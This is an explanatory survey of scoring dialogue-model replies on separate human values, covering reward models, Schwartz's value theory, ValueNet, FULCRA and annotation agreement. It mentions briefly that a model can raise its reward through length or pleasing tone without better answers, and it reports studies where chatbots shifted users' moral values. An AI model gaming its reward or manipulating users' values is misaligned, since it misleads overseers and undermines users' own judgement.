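# Learning separate scores for human values and using them to steer dialogue systems

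## Scoring a reply on several values instead of one

A dialogue system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. To judge which of several possible replies is best, developers usually use a scoring program that gives each reply a single number. Some researchers instead give each reply several numbers, one for each value it ought to respect, such as how far it favours the user's security or independence, or how harmless it is. They then use those numbers to influence what the system writes. Some of this work starts from psychologists' theories of what people care about in life, and some starts from chat assistants and the qualities that make an answer good. Both kinds use largely the same mathematics.

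### How a dialogue model learns from human preferences

The system's dialogue model is a language model that writes replies one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the user's message and the reply so far. The system picks a token, adds it to the reply and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026).

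A model first learns these probabilities by predicting the next token in a huge body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. This makes it good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a Llama model at this stage continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" by naming George W. Bush, then goes off topic, mentioning the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

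The classic method for that further training dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Developers first train the model to imitate good example answers. Next they ask people to compare pairs of replies and use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores replies. Finally, the dialogue model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the dialogue model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty usually limits how much this stage changes the model. Developers now combine this method with others, such as rewarding answers to mathematics problems that a computer can check, but Lambert still treats it as the main way to teach a model preferences that people find hard to state as rules.

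The reward model is itself usually a language model, retrained to produce a number where it would otherwise produce text. Zeng and colleagues describe a typical piece of its training data. A student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One reply suggests a polite apology and supplies a draft. The other advises the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. People prefer the polite reply, so the developers adjust the reward model to give it the higher score. The usual formula linking scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

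P(a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding five to every score would change none of the predictions. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

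### What a single number leaves out

The comparison between the two replies to the student records only which one won. Zeng and colleagues attribute the result to politeness and professionalism, which is plausible, but the winning reply is also longer and contains a draft the student can copy. A reward model could learn to reward any of these features. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that such comparisons also omit how strong the preference was and whether it reflected personal taste or a view of what is good for the public. InstructGPT's annotators considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but their feedback still became a single reward signal.

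*Open Rubric System* (2026) describes single-number reward models as the standard interface for training on human preferences. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *One Model for All* that training on a single number commits a dialogue model to one average preference, chosen by its developer, and gives users no direct way to ask for a different balance. A dialogue model can also raise its reward through length or a pleasing tone without answering any better, a problem that *RubricBench* (2026) connects with the opacity of a single score.

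Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business. The two most directly relevant values are self-direction, which means thinking and acting independently and choosing one's own goals, and security, which means safety and stability. A scorer rates each possible reply on both values, from −1 if the reply strongly opposes the value to 1 if it strongly promotes it. Each rating is a value score, and a reply's full list of value scores is its score vector.

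| Reply | Advice | Self-direction | Security | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Resign and start the business | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 |
| B | A few mild remarks on each side, no recommendation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | Keep the job | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The last column is a weighted sum, found by multiplying each score by a weight, here one half, and adding the results. Reply A gets 0.45 − 0.40 and reply B gets 0.025 + 0.025, so both total 0.05. A system that keeps only the sum cannot distinguish "resign" from "it depends", although the two replies could lead to very different outcomes for a user who follows them.

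When the scores for replies A and B add up to the same total, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an even chance that a person prefers A to B. That result could come from a population in which nobody much minds which reply they get, or from one in which half the people firmly want encouragement and the other half firmly do not. A single score fits both populations equally well, so a developer can't tell from it which one the system is serving.

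### Values, preferences and attributes

Many researchers call all of these considerations "preferences". Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The 79% figure is somewhat uncertain, since pairs of annotators agreed on that question only about three times in four. Lambert notes that the word "value" can also cause confusion, because in reinforcement learning it means an estimate of future reward and has nothing to do with ethics.

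Much of this work relies on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that carry over from one situation to the next and that each person ranks by importance. In this theory, self-direction and security conflict. Schwartz says people can pursue both, but only through different acts at different times. The user's question is hard because resigning is a single act.

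*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference as a "thin" concept, an ordering of two options with no reasons attached. A preference also depends on what the person currently understands about the options, as *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) points out. The user might prefer reply A on Monday and reply C on Tuesday because they learned what health insurance costs, even though they care about independence as much as before. Preferences can also have causes other than values. Somebody may choose C over A because they care about security, or because A was tiresome to read. The most basic criticism of preference data in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) is that it bundles values together with other signals.

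An attribute describes a text, and a reply can be long whether or not anyone values length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives factual accuracy, logical coherence, politeness and length as examples, and assumes that the importance of each attribute changes from one comparison to the next. Attributes and values can overlap, though. A rater can score a reply's helpfulness, just as they can score its length, but a person can also care about helpfulness for a lifetime. For scoring, the distinction between attributes and values often matters less than giving each one its own score, so "value dimension" can refer to anything scored separately, such as security or harmlessness.

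Separate scores would only partly satisfy the critics of preference data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that using a single number means assuming people can always trade their values off against each other, which they doubt. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Some people may find neither option better, yet not consider them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling such decisions in stages, by evaluating the options on each value, then weighing the values against each other where that is possible, and then deciding. A score vector keeps the evaluations separate from the weighing, but combining the scores in a weighted sum again assumes that the values can always be traded off.

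They also object that judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to achieve. Separate scores don't answer this objection as easily, since a scorer that treats helpfulness as a surface feature of the text will miss that aim. The labels on the dimensions can also hide disagreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value was mentioned by as many as a quarter of respondents. But some of those who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, while others meant expert opinion or a willingness to state unpopular views. These were short, quick answers from English-speaking crowdworkers, so the percentages deserve some caution. The ambiguity is harder to dismiss, and a separate "truthfulness" score would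 have the same problem.

### Whose values a score describes

Suppose the user with the secure job mentions two children and three months' savings, and the system, playing a cautious bank adviser, gives reply A. The reply expresses self-direction, but the user seems to care a good deal about security, and the persona the developer chose also calls for security. After reading the reply, the user may give independence more importance than before. "The security score of this conversation" could refer to the values expressed in the reply, the user's values, the persona's values or the reply's effect on the user's values, and these differ.

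Measuring the values a reply expresses is the most direct task, because the text can be read. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, did this for 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In their opening example, which is close to the running example here, a student wants career advice and the assistant has to balance financial security against personal fulfilment and family expectations. They used a language model to list the values in Claude's replies and, separately, the user's values, which let them examine whether Claude supported, reframed or resisted the user's values. Claude strongly resisted them in 3.0% of conversations.

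They counted even values that Claude's replies only implied, but to protect users' privacy, they counted users' values only when stated outright. They found no user values in 54.9% of the conversations and no Claude values in 1.4%, and much of that gap must come from the different rules.

A user's values are harder to infer, since a system sees only what the user types. *AI and My Values* (2026) had people chat casually with a chatbot for several weeks, then showed them the chatbot's portrait of their values. The study examined how people reacted to the portrait and did not set out to measure its accuracy. Designers also have to decide which values to look for. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) distinguish a person's broad ranking of values, which changes slowly over years, from the priorities active in a particular decision, which respond to the context. One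 anxious message about money is better evidence of the person's priorities in that context than of their broad ranking.

Designers choose a persona's values. In *VALUENET*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used personas made up of a few sentences, such as "I like to ski". They computed a score vector for each sentence and each reply, and rewarded the dialogue model when the vectors matched. They did not take the user's own values into account.

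Qiu and colleagues use the same scorer for replies, personas and speakers. It learned from people's judgements of whether short scenarios promote or hinder a value, so its scores describe a text. Using them to infer a speaker's values requires assuming that people talk about things that promote what they care about. For example, they infer from the phrase "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed" that the speaker values power and conformity. That may be right, but a parent could also say this because they are tired.

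Measuring what a reply encourages in the user's thinking afterwards takes an experiment. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults write advice on other people's real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. The researchers told the chatbots not to recommend anything and named no values in the instructions. Even so, the participants who had chatted then ranked personal interests higher relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without a chatbot.

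The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots argued for more lenient or more stringent moral judgements, and the changes in users' judgements had grown somewhat two weeks later. One experiment measured moral judgements and the other a ranking of values, so the durations are not strictly comparable. Even so, the result from Rahman and colleagues suggests that a reply like B, with scores near zero, may still change the user's values.

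### Judge, learn, steer

In the 2021 ValueNet paper, Qiu and colleagues state the aim of this line of research, which is to "learn a utility function for each dimension of value" and steer the system's replies accordingly. They use "utility", a term from economics, to mean the effect of a text on one value, which is the same thing as a value score. The score doesn't measure how much anyone cares about that value. That information is in a value profile, which lists how important each dimension is to a given person, group or persona. Reply A's score of 0.9 on self-direction is the same for everybody, but whether it is a reason to send the reply depends on the profile.

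Achieving this aim takes three steps: judging, learning and steering. First, people, or sometimes another language model, read texts and record whether each one promotes a value, opposes it or has no bearing on it, considering one value at a time. Researchers then fit a scoring function to these judgements so that it can score replies nobody has rated. For the advice to resign, it should return scores close to (0.9, −0.8).

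Researchers steer a dialogue model by using the scores to change what it writes. They can train the model until replies with the wanted scores become more likely, or leave it unchanged and intervene while it answers. Either way, somebody has to decide how much weight each value gets. He and colleagues want users to set these weights themselves and to be able to change them without anyone retraining the model.

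Each step depends on the one before it. If the raters treat any mention of danger as an attack on security, the scoring function will learn to give a low score to a reply that warns the user about running out of cash, and steering towards security will then remove the warning.

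## Which values to score separately

Researchers have to decide which values to ask about before anyone can rate a reply. Some take their dimensions from a psychological or moral theory. Others list the qualities they want in an answer, or look for patterns in records of which replies people preferred. The dimensions should cover what people care about without scoring the same thing twice. They should also give different scores to replies that a developer would want to tell apart, such as "resign" and "keep the job" in the example above.

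### Schwartz's ten values

Research on values in language models commonly starts from Schwartz's theory, as *Model vs. User* (2026) notes. Schwartz wanted a set of values that people in every society would recognise. According to the theory, such a set should exist because people everywhere have bodily needs, must coordinate with others and depend on their groups' survival. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the original ten values into nineteen. The table gives shortened definitions.

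| Value | What it is about | In the nineteen-value version | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Not divided | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Not divided | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Not divided | Self-enhancement |
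| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (public image) | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Personal; societal | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Rules; interpersonal | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition; humility | Conservation |
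| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance | Self-transcendence |

The rows follow the order of a circle, so universalism in the last row is also next to self-direction in the first. Conformity and tradition share one slice of the circle. A single action can often serve neighbouring values, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Defying authority, for example, fits both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. The four groups form two opposing pairs: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. The conflict between self-direction and security in the resignation example falls under the first pair.

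The evidence for this arrangement comes from questionnaires. Schwartz and colleagues asked 6,059 people in ten countries, about two thirds of them students, how similar they were to the people in 57 short descriptions, each about someone with particular goals. After dropping nine of the descriptions, they could separate all nineteen values statistically. On maps that placed related answers close together, at least 17 of the values had their own regions in 80% of the 15 samples. The order differed slightly from the theory, with benevolence and universalism largely swapping places in every sample. The circle may also be less universal than the theory implies. Strack and Dobewall followed up an earlier finding that it "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies".

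Schwartz's theory doesn't fix the number of values at ten. He called the division "arbitrary" in 1992 and later compared the circle of values to the continuum of colours. Qiu and colleagues kept to ten in ValueNet "for simplicity". But a finer division can matter. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the security of society tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, while concern for personal security did not predict this. A scorer with a single security dimension would treat replies about savings and border controls as promoting the same value.

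Neighbouring values can also be hard to tell apart. *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, a working paper, describes analyses of a large European survey in which some values overlapped so much that researchers proposed merging six of them into three pairs. Other researchers blamed the questions, which covered each value so broadly that some fit a different value better than the one they were meant to measure. Schwartz and colleagues accept that this happens but add that the ten values have fuzzy boundaries anyway. They responded by defining the values more narrowly.

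### Longer lists and other moral theories

In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) used 54 values, such as "have privacy" and "be neat and tidy". They took most of them from Schwartz's survey and added nine from other questionnaires after comparing the lists with real arguments. Two of the additions, "be logical" and "have an objective view", needed a category that Schwartz's theory lacks. This gap matters for a dialogue system because truthfulness was what people most often asked of AI in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey, yet none of Schwartz's ten values is about truth. Kiesel and colleagues file "be honest" under benevolence.

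The 54 values seem to cover arguments well. The crowdworkers who labelled 5,270 arguments submitted 48 descriptions of values they thought were missing, and the researchers placed most of them under existing values. But a long list leaves few examples of some values. Crowdworkers labelled about a quarter of the 5,020 American arguments with the value of being just, but only 0.2%, or around ten, with being neat and tidy. Programs trained to detect the values averaged 0.25 on the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed values and false alarms.

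A short list isn't necessarily easier to use. Moral foundations theory explains moral judgements in terms of five broad concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Kiesel and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to label arguments with these foundations, in which people often disagreed because the foundations were so vague.

For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 generate the values, rights and duties relevant to each of 31,000 everyday situations, instead of giving it a fixed list. They define values as goods or ideals that people pursue, rights as claims people have against others or society, and duties as obligations that hold whether or not one wants to fulfil them. GPT-4 also labelled each one as supporting the action, opposing it or potentially doing either. For example, honesty opposes lying to protect a friend's feelings,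 while the friend's well-being supports it.

This produced 218,000 entries. In the sample that crowdworkers checked, all three annotators approved 91% of the entries, and they suggested missing entries 0.35% of the time. This low rate is weaker evidence of good coverage than it looks, because people who have just read a plausible list have little reason to think of more.

The entries include about 4,200 different values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties. This variety helps explain a dilemma, but two replies might have no dimension in common, and no user could set a weight for every dimension. Duties are also hard to represent in a weighted sum, because Sorensen and colleagues describe them as reasons that competing concerns can't easily override, and a large enough gain on other dimensions can override any term in the sum.

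### Attributes chosen by designers

Developers of chat assistants usually start from the qualities of a good answer. Helpfulness and harmlessness are a common pair, and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset includes ratings for correctness, coherence and verbosity. Raters probably find these qualities easier to recognise in a reply than a value such as "universalism". Almost everybody wants correct and coherent answers, so a developer can aim for the same high scores on both for every user.

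Such a list can miss the values people disagree about. Advice to resign and advice to keep the job could be equally correct, coherent and brief, and a rater might well find them equally helpful, in which case both replies would get the same scores. *Model vs. User* distinguishes helpfulness and harmlessness, which are shared goals, from people's values, which conflict and leave no single right answer about which ones a model should express.

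*Value FULCRA* (2023) criticises the usual lists of principles and risks as unclear, hard to adapt and opaque. It proposes scoring model outputs on Schwartz's values, partly because this might reveal unlisted risks. For instance, a reply that encourages a dangerous stunt would score high on stimulation and low on security even if no category of harm covered stunts. The paper reports that, in a test on about 5,000 outputs, the values covered the familiar risks and pointed to possible new ones. Still, a low security score can only flag a reply for attention, because the advice to resign also scores low and may be good advice.

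Schwartz's values also leave out qualities such as coherence and length. A developer who wants career advice that is accurate and suits the user's values needs both quality dimensions and value dimensions.

### Finding dimensions in preference data

With a theory or a designer's list, somebody has to think of the right dimensions in advance. The alternative is to take comparisons that people have already made and look for the ways in which the replies differed. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, did this with 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. They call the result decomposed reward models, and build them as follows:

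1. An existing reward model or language model converts each prompt x and reply y into a long list of numbers, φ(x, y). One of the models they used gives 2,048 numbers.
2. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected reply's numbers from the preferred reply's: z = φ(x, preferred) − φ(x, rejected).
3. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It then finds the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In mathematical terms, the directions w₁, w₂, … are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ = E[zzᵀ].
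4. Each direction becomes a scoring function, rⱼ(x, y) = wⱼ · φ(x, y), which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products.
5. To suit a particular user, they test each direction on a few of that user's own comparisons and give more weight to those that predict them well.

Apart from a preliminary shift that makes the differences average zero, the third step ignores which reply people preferred. Leaving that shift aside, suppose the lists had only two numbers and one pair's difference was (3, 1). This pair would add 9 and 1 to the two variances in the matrix and 3 to the covariance. If the rater had chosen the other reply, the difference would be (−3, −1), which adds the same amounts. The components therefore describe how replies differ, and Luo and colleagues have to consider both wⱼ and −wⱼ to find out which way a preference runs. Their mathematical argument linking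 the components to preference learning assumes that the differences average zero, but in that case a vector of zeros maximises their formula, so the case for the method depends on its test results.

The first component seems to measure roughly what an ordinary reward model does. Used alone, it chose the better reply 73.5% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 73.3% for a single-score model built on the same base model.

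Luo and colleagues tried each of the top 100 components on test comparisons that already had attribute labels and noted which did best, rather than inspecting the other components and naming them. One component was right 96% of the time on humour, but it also tied for first place on user-friendliness, at 80%. Another came top for both storytelling and creativity, so components and attributes don't match one to one. Picking the best of 100 also inflates the results. On 80 comparisons, roughly the size of the smaller test sets, the best of 100 random guessers would be right about 64% of the time. The humour result is far above that, so the component has picked up something real, but calling it a "humour dimension" would go too far.

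Random directions were also useful, especially with the smaller base model. With weights fitted to five comparisons for each attribute, the decomposed model built on that base averaged 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for a single score. Random directions reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many directions to choose from. With a larger base model, random directions helped much less, and the principal components kept a clear lead.

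In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) want dimensions that people can understand. They also convert the two replies in each pair into numbers and subtract one set from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from about four of 32 learned features. A language model receives five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if it also fits the feature on other pairs. They estimate how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, allowing for length.

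Across seven datasets, these features achieved about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters had explained their choices in writing. Of these explanations, 60% matched at least one feature active in the pair being rated, compared with 33% for a random set of inactive features.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that raters express in it. If both replies in every pair are secular, raters can't show whether they would prefer a religious one, and no analysis of their choices will reveal it. People in two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models, and the features found there mostly concerned tone and whether the model would answer at all. Community Alignment used one model to write four deliberately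 different replies, and the features found there concerned content, such as social justice or the environment.

Discovery therefore can't guarantee good coverage. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They searched six public preference datasets for comparisons illustrating 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and couldn't find enough for 17 of the values.

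Features that do appear can be misleading. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, even though three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those questions. A scorer that learned to mark it down everywhere would wrongly penalize replies to a user who asked about it.

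### The argument for values over recorded preferences

The main reason for starting from a theory of values is that a dialogue system needs preferences that carry over to new questions. A preference for replies that leave out sustainability is specific to the questions people were asking. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *VALUEFLOW*, which combines Schwartz's values with moral foundations, rights and duties. Some of the argument's premises are much better supported than others.

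There is good evidence that recorded preferences are unstable. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes helped replies win on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots, but hurt them in HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly found a preference for politeness in other feedback datasets but not in chatbot arena votes. People may also have no settled opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often construct a preference on the spot. Removing highly inconsistent raters from the study's data changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

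The argument then depends on values being more stable than preferences. Schwartz partly builds this stability into the definition of a value, but a definition can't make raters consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say the failures they describe are common in the judgements about values that matter most for aligning AI. A rater asked whether a reply promotes universalism may make up an answer on the spot too.

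Values must also explain preferences, so that knowing someone's values helps predict what they would choose in a new case. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) similarly recommends measuring basic values because separate questions about religion, politics and work give only a piecemeal picture. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that values help with prediction when they gave language models value profiles and had them predict answers to opinion surveys. One model's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% on the religion part of the test, but only some attributes showed gains of more than ten points. Schwartz says a value guides action when it is both important to the person and relevant to the situation, so a profile alone won't determine what somebody prefers.

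Even if Schwartz's circle holds for people, a dialogue system has to score texts. The circle describes conflicts between values within a single act, but a reply can recommend several acts. "Keep the job and build the business at weekends until it pays" promotes both self-direction and security, so it should score high on both. If researchers forced the scores to follow the circle, they would penalise the kind of compromise that the user might find most helpful.

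It is also unclear whether training a model to follow one value makes it follow others with similar meanings. Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time and measured how far they then followed others. These effects had a correlation of only 0.05 with the similarity between the values' written descriptions, compared with 0.45 for similarity in the models' internal activity, recorded on replies for and against each value.

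They then used internal activity to sort a larger set of values into four clusters, which they named attunement, rigour, stewardship and integrity. Overall, these clusters matched the effects of training better than a 16-category scheme that draws on Schwartz, though in one of the eight training set-ups the two did almost equally well. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a model trained on "benevolence" to learn everything psychologists include under that word. Schwartz's categories could still be useful for scoring, because users may want to weigh two values separately even if models tend to learn them together.

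## Collecting human judgements on each value

Once researchers have chosen their values, they need people to judge how texts bear on each one. Suppose the user who is thinking of leaving a secure job also receives a fourth reply, D, which recommends keeping the job and building the business at weekends. The table shows how one rater might judge all four replies on security alone, depending on which question the rater is asked.

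| Question | Possible answer | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply support security, oppose it or have no bearing on it? | A opposes, B has no bearing, C and D support | Direction | Any difference between C and D |
| How strongly, from −10 to 10? | A −8, B 0, C 9, D 6 | Direction and strength | Whether another rater means the same by 6 |
| Which of two replies is better on security? | C rather than D | The order of one pair | Whether either reply supports security |
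| How do the replies rank on security? | C, D, B, A | The order of all four | Where support ends and opposition begins |

The first question is the easiest to answer, but it doesn't allow for mixed cases. For example, advice to resign after saving a year's expenses both threatens and protects security. A rater who can't decide may answer "no bearing", which would give mixed texts the same label as irrelevant ones.

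A rating scale lets people record how strongly a text expresses a value, but people use the numbers differently. The scale's range also limits what they can record. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly social media posts expressed each of Schwartz's nineteen values. The scale had no negative numbers, so raters couldn't show that a post opposed a value.

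Comparisons avoid arguments about numbers, since two raters can agree that C beats D without agreeing on a score for either. But a comparison doesn't show whether either reply promotes the value. If one reply advised resigning today and the other advised resigning next month, one would still win on security. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out another limit in *HelpSteer2*. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, so comparing replies to the same prompt shows how answers to the career question rank, but not whether career advice promotes security more than advice about door locks does.

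### How ValueNet's workers labelled scenarios

Qiu and colleagues used the three-way question for ValueNet. They searched Social Chemistry 101, a large collection of everyday situations and social norms, for keywords linked to each of Schwartz's ten values. Some keywords came from Schwartz's definitions. Others came from a word-association tool and from using a language model to find words with similar meanings. People checked the lists. The search produced 21,374 scenarios averaging about 12 tokens each.

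Qiu and colleagues then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the definition of one value throughout, along with three worked examples, and had to answer a practice question correctly before starting. Two of the form's ten questions were hidden checks, drawn from 100 scenarios that two doctoral students had labelled identically. Of the 681 workers who took part, 443 passed. Four workers labelled each scenario "yes", "no" or "unrelated", which became 1, −1 and 0.

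The workers agreed 64.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur even if they answered at random, so Qiu and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa (κ) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If workers used the three answers about equally often, chance agreement would be one third and κ would be (0.649 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 0.47, close to the reported 0.48. The workers' agreement was therefore a little under halfway between chance and perfect, after a screening test that a third of them failed.

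The dataset contains few complete score vectors. Kim and colleagues, who reused it, counted about 17,000 different texts among its 21,000 entries, so most texts have a label for only one value. The scoring function has to supply the other nine scores. Because of the keyword search, the entries for security mostly contain language associated with security. Workers rarely had to decide whether a sentence without such language, like "resign and start the business", is relevant to security.

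### What happens when researchers remove disagreement

Qiu and colleagues wanted attitudes that people commonly share, so they kept only scenarios on which at least three of the four workers agreed. They give 21,374 as both the number of scenarios they selected and the size of the final dataset, so it is unclear how many they removed.

A rule like this detects controversy fairly poorly. If people split evenly over whether a scenario promotes or opposes a value, four workers chosen at random will still give at least three matching answers 62.5% of the time, and the resulting label will be a matter of chance. If 80% of people agree about a scenario, the rule will discard it about 15% of the time. Many contested scenarios therefore stay in with an arbitrary label, and a vote of three to one produces the same label as a unanimous one.

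Qiu and colleagues also released an "augmented" version of the dataset, which labels scenarios with less agreement as "unrelated". This seems worse than leaving them out. If two workers think that making a child sleep alone is caring and two think it is unkind, all four still think the scenario is related to benevolence.

Epstein and colleagues have the best evidence that much of the disagreement between raters doesn't come from carelessness or misunderstanding, which would be good reasons to remove it. They collected 32,370 sets of ratings from 1,079 Americans on 5,211 posts from X, with a median of six raters per post. The raters first had to complete training on the values and pass a test. All the raters of one post about invisible disabilities saw concern for everyone's welfare in it, and none saw tradition. But they disagreed a good deal about humility, because some took the post as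 a reminder not to assume too much about other people.

Epstein and colleagues measured agreement by comparing how two raters ordered the nineteen values for the same post. The average rank correlation was 0.201, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. They call this a very conservative measure. If each rater finds one value in a post and they choose different ones, the correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that the other seventeen are absent. If both find no values, the correlation can't be calculated and the pair is left out, even though the raters agree perfectly. On a simpler measure, the average rater was 1.1 points away from the other raters' average on the seven-point scale. The gap was about 1.6 points for humility and caring, and 0.4 for personal security.

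For eight of the nineteen values, how much a rater cared about the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. The eight include both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security, the values at stake in the user's decision about the job. A rater who cares a lot about security may see more of it in the advice to keep the job. Clearer instructions won't remove these differences, and a majority vote only reflects what the more common kind of rater saw.

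Predictions also improved when Epstein and colleagues took account of how each person had answered 25 calibration questions. The correlation between the predictions and that person's ratings rose from 0.294 to 0.334. This wouldn't have happened if the answers were purely careless, although some of the gain may come from the extra ratings used to train the personalised version.

### Short scenarios and North American raters

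A sentence of a dozen tokens leaves out much of what a rater needs to know. "Keep the job" promotes security if the employer is sound, but not if it is about to go bankrupt. Replies in a conversation depend even more on context. A rater can't tell which value "Yes, I would" expresses without reading the question. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios lack context. They chose single sentences partly because they suited the models of the time and made it practical to collect many labels.

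The ValueNet paper also states that its data represents English-speaking cultures in North America, so a scorer trained on it can learn only that region's judgements. Schwartz's list of values draws on surveys in 82 countries, but judgements about particular acts can still differ between countries. For example, people in two countries could share a definition of conformity and disagree about whether moving out of one's parents' home at 18 violates it.

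### Labels for whole replies

Two datasets from 2023 and 2024 label complete replies to a user, most of them written by language models, instead of everyday scenarios. Later work built on both designs. The first, FULCRA, consists of 5,000 model replies to 2,500 questions, many of which were written to provoke harmful answers, such as one about how much hitmen cost. The labels run from −1 to 1, as in ValueNet, but cover 58 specific value items. Researchers convert these into labels for Schwartz's ten values, so every reply has a complete score vector.

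Judging 58 items for thousands of replies would take people a very long time, so GPT-4 did most of the work. The process described in *Value FULCRA* has the following steps:

1. GPT-4 labels each reply five times, using different prompts. One asks for all the relevant items at once, another goes through them one by one, and a third changes their order.
2. The most common of the five answers becomes the provisional label for each item.
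3. Where the five answers are too inconsistent, three people with master's degrees in psychology see the provisional labels and revise them.

As a check, the three people and GPT-4 labelled 200 replies from scratch. GPT-4's answers to different prompts were at least about as consistent as the three people's answers, at around 0.65 for the 58 items and 0.72 for the ten values. GPT-4 was therefore fairly reliable, but it could still have repeated the same mistakes across prompts. The three people agreed much more when they revised GPT-4's labels than when they started afresh. The paper treats this as evidence in favour of the labels, but seeing the same suggestions would also bring people's answers closer together.

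The choice of questions limits what a model can learn from FULCRA. Security, conformity and benevolence appear often in the replies, while hedonism and stimulation are rare, as one would expect from questions about crime and abuse. The dataset therefore has few examples for learning to score ordinary advice about how to live.

HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, contains 10,681 prompts with two replies each. About 1,000 people in the United States rated the replies from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They read both replies to a prompt one after the other so that their scores would reflect the difference between the two. At least three people rated each reply. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and the dataset includes only the three ratings that agreed most closely.

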